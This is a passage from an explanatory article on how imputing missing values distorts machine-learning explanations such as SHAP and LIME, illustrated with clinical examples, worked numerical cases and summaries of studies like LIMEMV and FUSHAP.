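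No definition reliably improved accuracy, but the study could have missed a useful effect. The odds ratios for accuracy ranged from 0.76 to 1.19. For the highest ratio, the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, that interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 77% to 87% with one. The study therefore can't rule out a gain of seven percentage points, which would matter to a bank.

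The rise in confidence is better established, but there was no sign that decisions improved with it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The two definitions that raised confidence most were also the ones their fast program approximated worst, so some participants may have gained confidence from attributions that were wrong even by the definition they were meant to follow.

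Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and most participants knew little about the subject of the dataset they reviewed. The experiment was too short to show whether they learned which explanations to distrust. It also showed only four features, so participants couldn't see any differences further down the ranking.

### Match the test to the claim

"This imputation is better" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

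| Claim | Test that can support it | What the test can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| The attributions match their definition | Artificial data with exact answers | Whether the definition suits the user's question, or whether the method works as well on real data |
| The replacement values fit the kept ones | Reconstructing hidden values, with controls | Whether replacements should fit the kept values |
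| Top-ranked features change this model's output | Deletion or insertion with several fills | Which fill is right |
| Top-ranked features help to predict the outcome | ROAR | Whether the original model uses them |
| People decide better with the explanation | A study that measures their decisions | Whether the explanation describes the model |

Someone comparing two imputations can at least test the explanations from each with both fills. If the same explanation does better both times, its advantage doesn't depend on being tested with the fill used to make it. In Blücher and colleagues' comparison, the explanations made with training patches came first or within 0.001 of first under three of the four fills. But two of those three fills covered each patch with a single colour. Under the only fill that blended into the picture, the same explanations were 0.048 behind. Averaging over several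 fills is therefore fairer only if the fills differ enough from one another.

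## When values are missing from the records themselves

A patient's record may have no albumin level because nobody ordered the test. An explainer can restore a value that it has hidden, but not one that nobody recorded. Usually an imputer fills in a number before the model runs, and the explainer then attributes part of the prediction to that number as if someone had measured it.

*The Challenge of Imputation in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Models* (Ahmad, Eckert and Teredesai, 2019), an early warning about imputed values in explanations, describes a model that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. For one patient, LIME listed an imputed albumin level of 2.4 as the third most important reason for the prediction. A doctor who checks the chart will find no albumin test and may stop trusting the system.

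An explanation based on an imputed value could be more dangerous if the doctor doesn't check whether the value was measured. Suppose an explanation attributes a patient's low risk to a low level of troponin, a protein that doctors measure when they suspect a heart attack. If the level was imputed because nobody ran the test, a doctor who misses this may assume that a colleague has already ruled out a heart attack. Ahmad and colleagues wanted such explanations to carry a disclaimer, although they expected some users to rely too much on the explanations anyway.

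### Why the value is missing

How well an imputer can guess depends on why the value is missing. The statistician Donald Rubin distinguished three kinds of missingness in 1976, and their names are easy to misread:

- Missing completely at random means that every patient is equally likely to lack the value, for example because a technician drops one blood sample in a hundred.
- Missing at random means that the chance of a gap depends only on values that are in the record. An example is a doctor who orders a urea test only if the recorded temperature is abnormal.
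- Missing not at random means that the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, as when nurses write down a heart rate only if it is abnormal.

An imputer that uses the other features can work well in the urea example. In the heart-rate example, it learns only from patients with abnormal heart rates but has to fill in values for patients with normal ones. These two situations are hard to tell apart in real data because the values needed to distinguish them are missing.

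The absence of a test can also be informative. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* gives the example of a family doctor who sees no need to measure a patient's cholesterol. The doctor has probably judged the patient's risk of heart disease to be low, so a patient with no cholesterol result may have a better outlook than one with a result.

*Preserving Informative Presence* measured this effect for a hospital early warning score. A model that used five vital signs and age had an AUROC of 0.831. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the predicted event than to a random patient who doesn't. Adding a yes-or-no feature for whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests, without their results, raised the AUROC to 0.849. The full score, which also uses the results, worked better with missing results set to normal than with an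 imputer filling in averages or predictions from other features.

### One missing value, three explanations

Suppose a model computes 2x₁ + x₂. The average of x₁ is 50 and the average of x₂ is 20, so the average prediction is 120. One person has x₂ = 30 and no recorded x₁.

If the imputer fills in the mean of x₁, 50, the output is 130. The marginal attributions are 2 × (50 − 50) = 0 for x₁ and 30 − 20 = 10 for x₂. Another imputer models x₁ as rising by 1 on average when x₂ rises by 1, so it fills in 60. The output is now 150 and the attributions are 20 and 10, so two thirds of the total attribution goes to a value that was never measured.

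The imputer calculated that 60 from x₂, as 30 + x₂. We can therefore explain the imputer and the model as one system, whose output for people without a recorded x₁ is

$$g(x_2)=2(30+x_2)+x_2=60+3x_2$$

This gives 150 for x₂ = 30 and 120 for the average x₂, so x₂ gets all 30 points.

| Treatment of the missing x₁ | Output | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the mean, 50 | 130 | 0 | 10 |
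| Fill in 60, predicted from x₂ | 150 | 20 | 10 |
| Explain imputer and model together | 150 | 0 | 30 |

The second row correctly describes what the model did with the numbers it received, which is useful to an engineer debugging only the model. A doctor deciding which measurement to double-check needs the third row, because if the recorded x₂ is too high by 1, the prediction is too high by 3, not 1.

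The third row compares this person with others who also lack x₁. If the comparison instead uses people with a recorded x₁, the explainer can treat the gap as an input and remove it. Keeping x₂ = 30 and drawing x₁ from those people gives an average output of 130, while keeping the gap and drawing x₂ gives 120. The gap then gets ½(120 − 120) + ½(150 − 130) = 10 points, and x₂ gets the other 20.

The zero in the first row illustrates a general result. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a linear model with one feature, any value filled in with the mean gets an attribution of zero. Analysts often measure a feature's importance by the average size of its attributions. If 40% of the records lack the value, 40% of the terms in that average are zero, so the feature looks less important because it was measured less often.

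### Good predictions with different explanations

Vo and colleagues also tested how far imputation changes SHAP values on datasets of California house prices, diabetes, handwritten digits and glass types. They removed 20% to 80% of the values completely at random, filled the gaps with six imputers and compared the new SHAP values with those from a model fitted to the complete data. They also tried XGBoost without imputation, since its trees learn which branch to use when a value is missing. The table shows average squared errors for the house-price data, so lower is better.

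| Method | Prediction error, 20% missing | SHAP error, 20% missing | Prediction error, 80% missing | SHAP error, 80% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.254 | 0.175 | 0.243 | 0.136 |
| MICE (a regression for each feature in turn) | 0.239 | 0.077 | 0.263 | 0.090 |
| DIMV (Gaussian formula) | 0.239 | 0.054 | 0.260 | 0.073 |
| MissForest (random forests) | 0.174 | 0.061 | 0.233 | 0.098 |
| SOFT-IMPUTE (a few underlying patterns) | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.254 | 0.106 |
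| GAIN (neural networks) | 0.317 | 0.217 | 0.293 | 0.151 |
| XGBoost without imputation | 0.223 | 0.354 | 0.231 | 0.346 |

With 20% of values missing, MissForest led to the best predictions, but DIMV kept the SHAP values closest to the originals. Such mismatches probably occur because a model can compensate for a badly filled feature by relying more on a correlated one. This hardly changes its predictions but shifts attribution to the correlated feature.

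Vo and colleagues conclude that using XGBoost directly on incomplete data can seriously harm explanations. The table doesn't establish this, because the reference SHAP values came from a linear regression. XGBoost's error therefore includes the difference between the two kinds of model. A fair test would compare the SHAP values from XGBoost trained on incomplete data with those from XGBoost trained on the complete data.

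Most prediction errors for the house prices barely grew when the share of missing values rose from 20% to 80%, which is also odd. The diabetes results look more plausible, with DIMV's prediction error rising from 0.150 to 0.574. When 20% or 40% of the diabetes values were missing, DIMV had the best predictions and the lowest or joint-lowest SHAP error, so one imputer can be best at both.

In 2024, Baysal Erez, Flokstra and colleagues compared seven imputers in *The Impact of Missing Data Imputation on Model Performance and Explainability*. They removed 10%, 50% or 70% of the training values from three small datasets and trained random forests on the filled-in data. Some gaps were completely random, and others depended on the values that were missing. The best imputer depended on whether they judged the imputers by the accuracy of the filled-in values, the model's predictions or its SHAP values.

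On their two datasets with few features, at 70% missing, SOFT-IMPUTE's guesses were the closest to the removed values, yet the random forest trained on them was the least accurate, at 82%. A neural-network imputer made the worst guesses but led to the highest accuracy, 90%. Filling in the mean usually changed the SHAP values more than the other methods did. The datasets had only 73 to 150 records and each experiment ran five times, so the exact rankings could easily change. Still, both studies give analysts reason to check explanations separately rather than assume that good predictions mean good attributions.

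### Fill the gap more than once

Filling in a single value of 60 hides the fact that 50 or 70 would also have been plausible. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values, completes the data once with each, repeats the analysis and combines the results. If five draws for the missing x₁ are 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, its attributions are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, with an average of 20.

Rubin's rules give the uncertainty of such an average. With m imputations, the total variance is

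$$T=W+\left(1+\frac1m\right)B$$

W is the average variance within each completed dataset, such as the variance from fitting the model to a limited sample. B is the variance between the results from the different datasets, which is 250 here. If we ignore other sources of error, W is 0 and T is 1.2 × 250 = 300, so the standard error is about 17. Reporting the credit for x₁ as 20 ± 17 shows the reader how much uncertainty comes from imputing the missing value.

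In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) tested whether this gives accurate margins of error for a feature's importance across a whole dataset. They generated 1,000 records from known formulas and removed 10%, 20% or 40% of the values. They compared single imputation, using the mean or MissForest, with multiple imputation, using two versions of MICE and 10, 20 or 40 completed datasets depending on how much was missing. They then retrained the model on resampled data, calculated 95% confidence intervals and repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each setting.

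Single imputation understated the uncertainty, so the intervals for SHAP importance and permutation importance contained the right value much less often than they should, especially after filling in the mean. With multiple imputation, coverage was close to 95% in most cases. This was partly luck, because resampling tends to understate the variance and MICE tends to overstate it. Golchian and Wright warn that these errors may not cancel out elsewhere. Coverage could also be worse when values were missing not at random.

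They also removed 40% of the values from data on 1,599 red wines. The squared error in predicting quality was 0.41 with complete data, 0.42 with MICE and 0.48 after filling in the mean. Alcohol was the most important feature, but filling in the mean made it look far less important, because the mean replaced the very high and very low levels that showed alcohol's effect. The confidence intervals also became narrower than with complete data, which would have made the analyst more confident even though the results were less accurate.

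### A dip in the risk curve

Some imputation errors are visible in plots of an additive model's curves. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) uses such plots to examine a model of deaths in intensive care. One of the model's features is the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs get oxygen into the blood. Low values are dangerous, and values around 1,000 are healthy.

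The curve showed risk falling as the P/F ratio rose, with a sharp extra dip at about 323. Clinicians often pinch a patient's fingertip and skip the full measurement if the colour returns quickly. As a result, 60% of patients, most of them probably healthy, had no recorded ratio. The imputer had given them all the mean of the others, 323.6, so the model learned to associate that value with low risk.

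The dip hardly affects the model's overall accuracy, because the prediction is right for the many healthy patients at that point. But a patient whose measured ratio is 323 is at elevated risk, and the model predicts low risk. A black box trained on the same data would probably make the same mistake, and a SHAP explanation would then list the ratio as a reason for the low predicted risk. Someone reading only that explanation couldn't tell what caused the mistake.

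More advanced imputers didn't solve the problem. MissForest and an imputer that copies from similar patients also filled in values well below 1,000, because they had learned from patients whose doctors were worried enough to order the measurement. The filled-in values were spread over a wide range, so they lowered the predicted risk for more of the sick patients. Chen and colleagues' automatic check, which looks for a sharp bend in the curve at the feature's mean, flagged 4 of 13 continuous features, but it would probably miss errors spread out like this.

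One recommendation is to give missing values a code of their own, as surrogate models do for hidden features. The code must mean the same thing in use as it did in training. In a set of pneumonia records, heart rate was missing for 91% of patients and entered as 0, and no recorded heart rate fell between 38 and 125. The model correctly gave 0 the lowest risk, but it gave normal heart rates a raised risk because the training data contained none. If a hospital started recording every heart rate, the predictions for healthy patients would become wrong. An expert could fix this by flattening the heart rate curve by hand. That wouldn't work for the P/F ratio, because healthy patients with an imputed value of 323.6 share a point on the curve with sick patients whose measured value is 323.6.

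### Let the model and the explanation show the gap

A missingness indicator is an extra feature that is 1 if a value is missing and 0 otherwise. With it, an explanation can attribute a prediction to the fact that albumin was not measured instead of to a filled-in albumin level. Ahmad and colleagues tried an extreme version on hospital records, training a model only on whether each test result existed. Its predictions of the length of stay were off by 2.46 days on average, compared with 2.08 days for a model that used the results and filled the gaps with MICE, and 4.09 days for a model restricted to features with no gaps.

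Most developers would keep the results and add the indicators. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records (2025)*, a study of bloodstream infections, found that adding indicators to imputation generally improved predictions and that the choice of imputer mattered less. *Imputation for prediction (2024)* also found that indicators generally help. When the researchers shuffled the indicators within each record, predictions got worse or, with XGBoost, stayed the same, so the benefit came from knowing which values were missing, not just how many.

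Indicators can double the number of features, which makes an explanation harder to read. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, limit the number by penalising every term in an additive model, so an indicator stays only if it improves the predictions enough. Accuracy was similar to or better than that of earlier methods, with far fewer terms. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) instead trains models that rarely need a missing value. Such a decision tree might use blood pressure only for patients who usually have it on file.

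Explanation methods can also accept gaps directly. If a model such as XGBoost runs on incomplete records, filling the gaps just for LIME means explaining a record that the model never received. Cinquini, Giannotti and colleagues therefore developed LIMEMV, which they describe in *Handling Missing Values in Local Post-hoc Explainability*. It works in three steps:

1. Create thousands of variations of the record, with the missing features left blank.
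2. Fill some of the blanks, so that each feature is missing about as often as in the real data.
3. Run the model on the variations and fit a small decision tree to its outputs. The tree can handle blanks, and its splits give the importance of each feature, including the missing ones.

Cinquini and colleagues explained the same records before and after removing values completely at random, and measured how similar the two explanations were on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. On census data about income, LIMEMV scored 0.77 and ordinary LIME 0.47 when both filled gaps from similar records. On credit data from FICO, LIMEMV scored 0.49 and LIME 0.68. LIMEMV scored highest on three of the seven datasets.

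It also changed the importance of the recorded features the least on all seven. However, its trees use few features, and a feature that gets zero both times counts as unchanged. The test also counts every change as a fault, although an explanation should change if the model has learned something from the fact that a value is missing.

### Importance of a test, or of a test people order

Suppose a scan predicts a disease extremely well, but doctors order it for only 2% of patients. *Feature Importance Metrics in the Presence of Missing Data* (von Kleist, Wendland and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how important a feature would be if it were measured for everyone from how important it is under current measurement practice. The scan could rank first if every patient had one, but near the bottom under current practice. A hospital deciding whether to order more scans needs the first ranking.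 *AICO* (2025), which presents a statistical test for feature importance, notes that the second may be more relevant to a developer who expects the same gaps once the model is in use.

Estimating the first kind by imputation is risky when whole groups of features are missing, as when only one of several hospitals performs cognitive tests. Filled-in values change how features vary together, so v(S) is wrong by a different amount for each kept set, and the errors don't cancel in the Shapley formula. In *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that imputation produced errors up to 3.1 times as large as those of methods that don't impute. On data from several medical centres, imputation could do worse than ignoring the incomplete centres.

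The FUSHAP method estimates feature importance at a site that measured every feature, then uses the features recorded at other sites to reduce the random error. It leaves out sites whose patients appear too different. In simulations, its squared error was one-third to one-half that of imputation. But it needs at least one site with complete records, and it estimates importance for a population rather than for individual patients.

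An analyst with a single dataset can at least check whether the ranking holds when missing values are handled differently. *ITU-DESC (2026)* did this for a dementia risk score based on UK Biobank, a large collection of British health records. The original model had 38 features, and its imputer filled each gap with a random draw that did not depend on anything else about the person. The researchers then trained a second model that could handle missing values without imputation. The same six features, including age and a genetic risk score for Alzheimer's disease, were at the top of both SHAP rankings, while years of mobile phone use fell from 25th to 34th. The researchers based their interpretation mainly on features that ranked high in both models.
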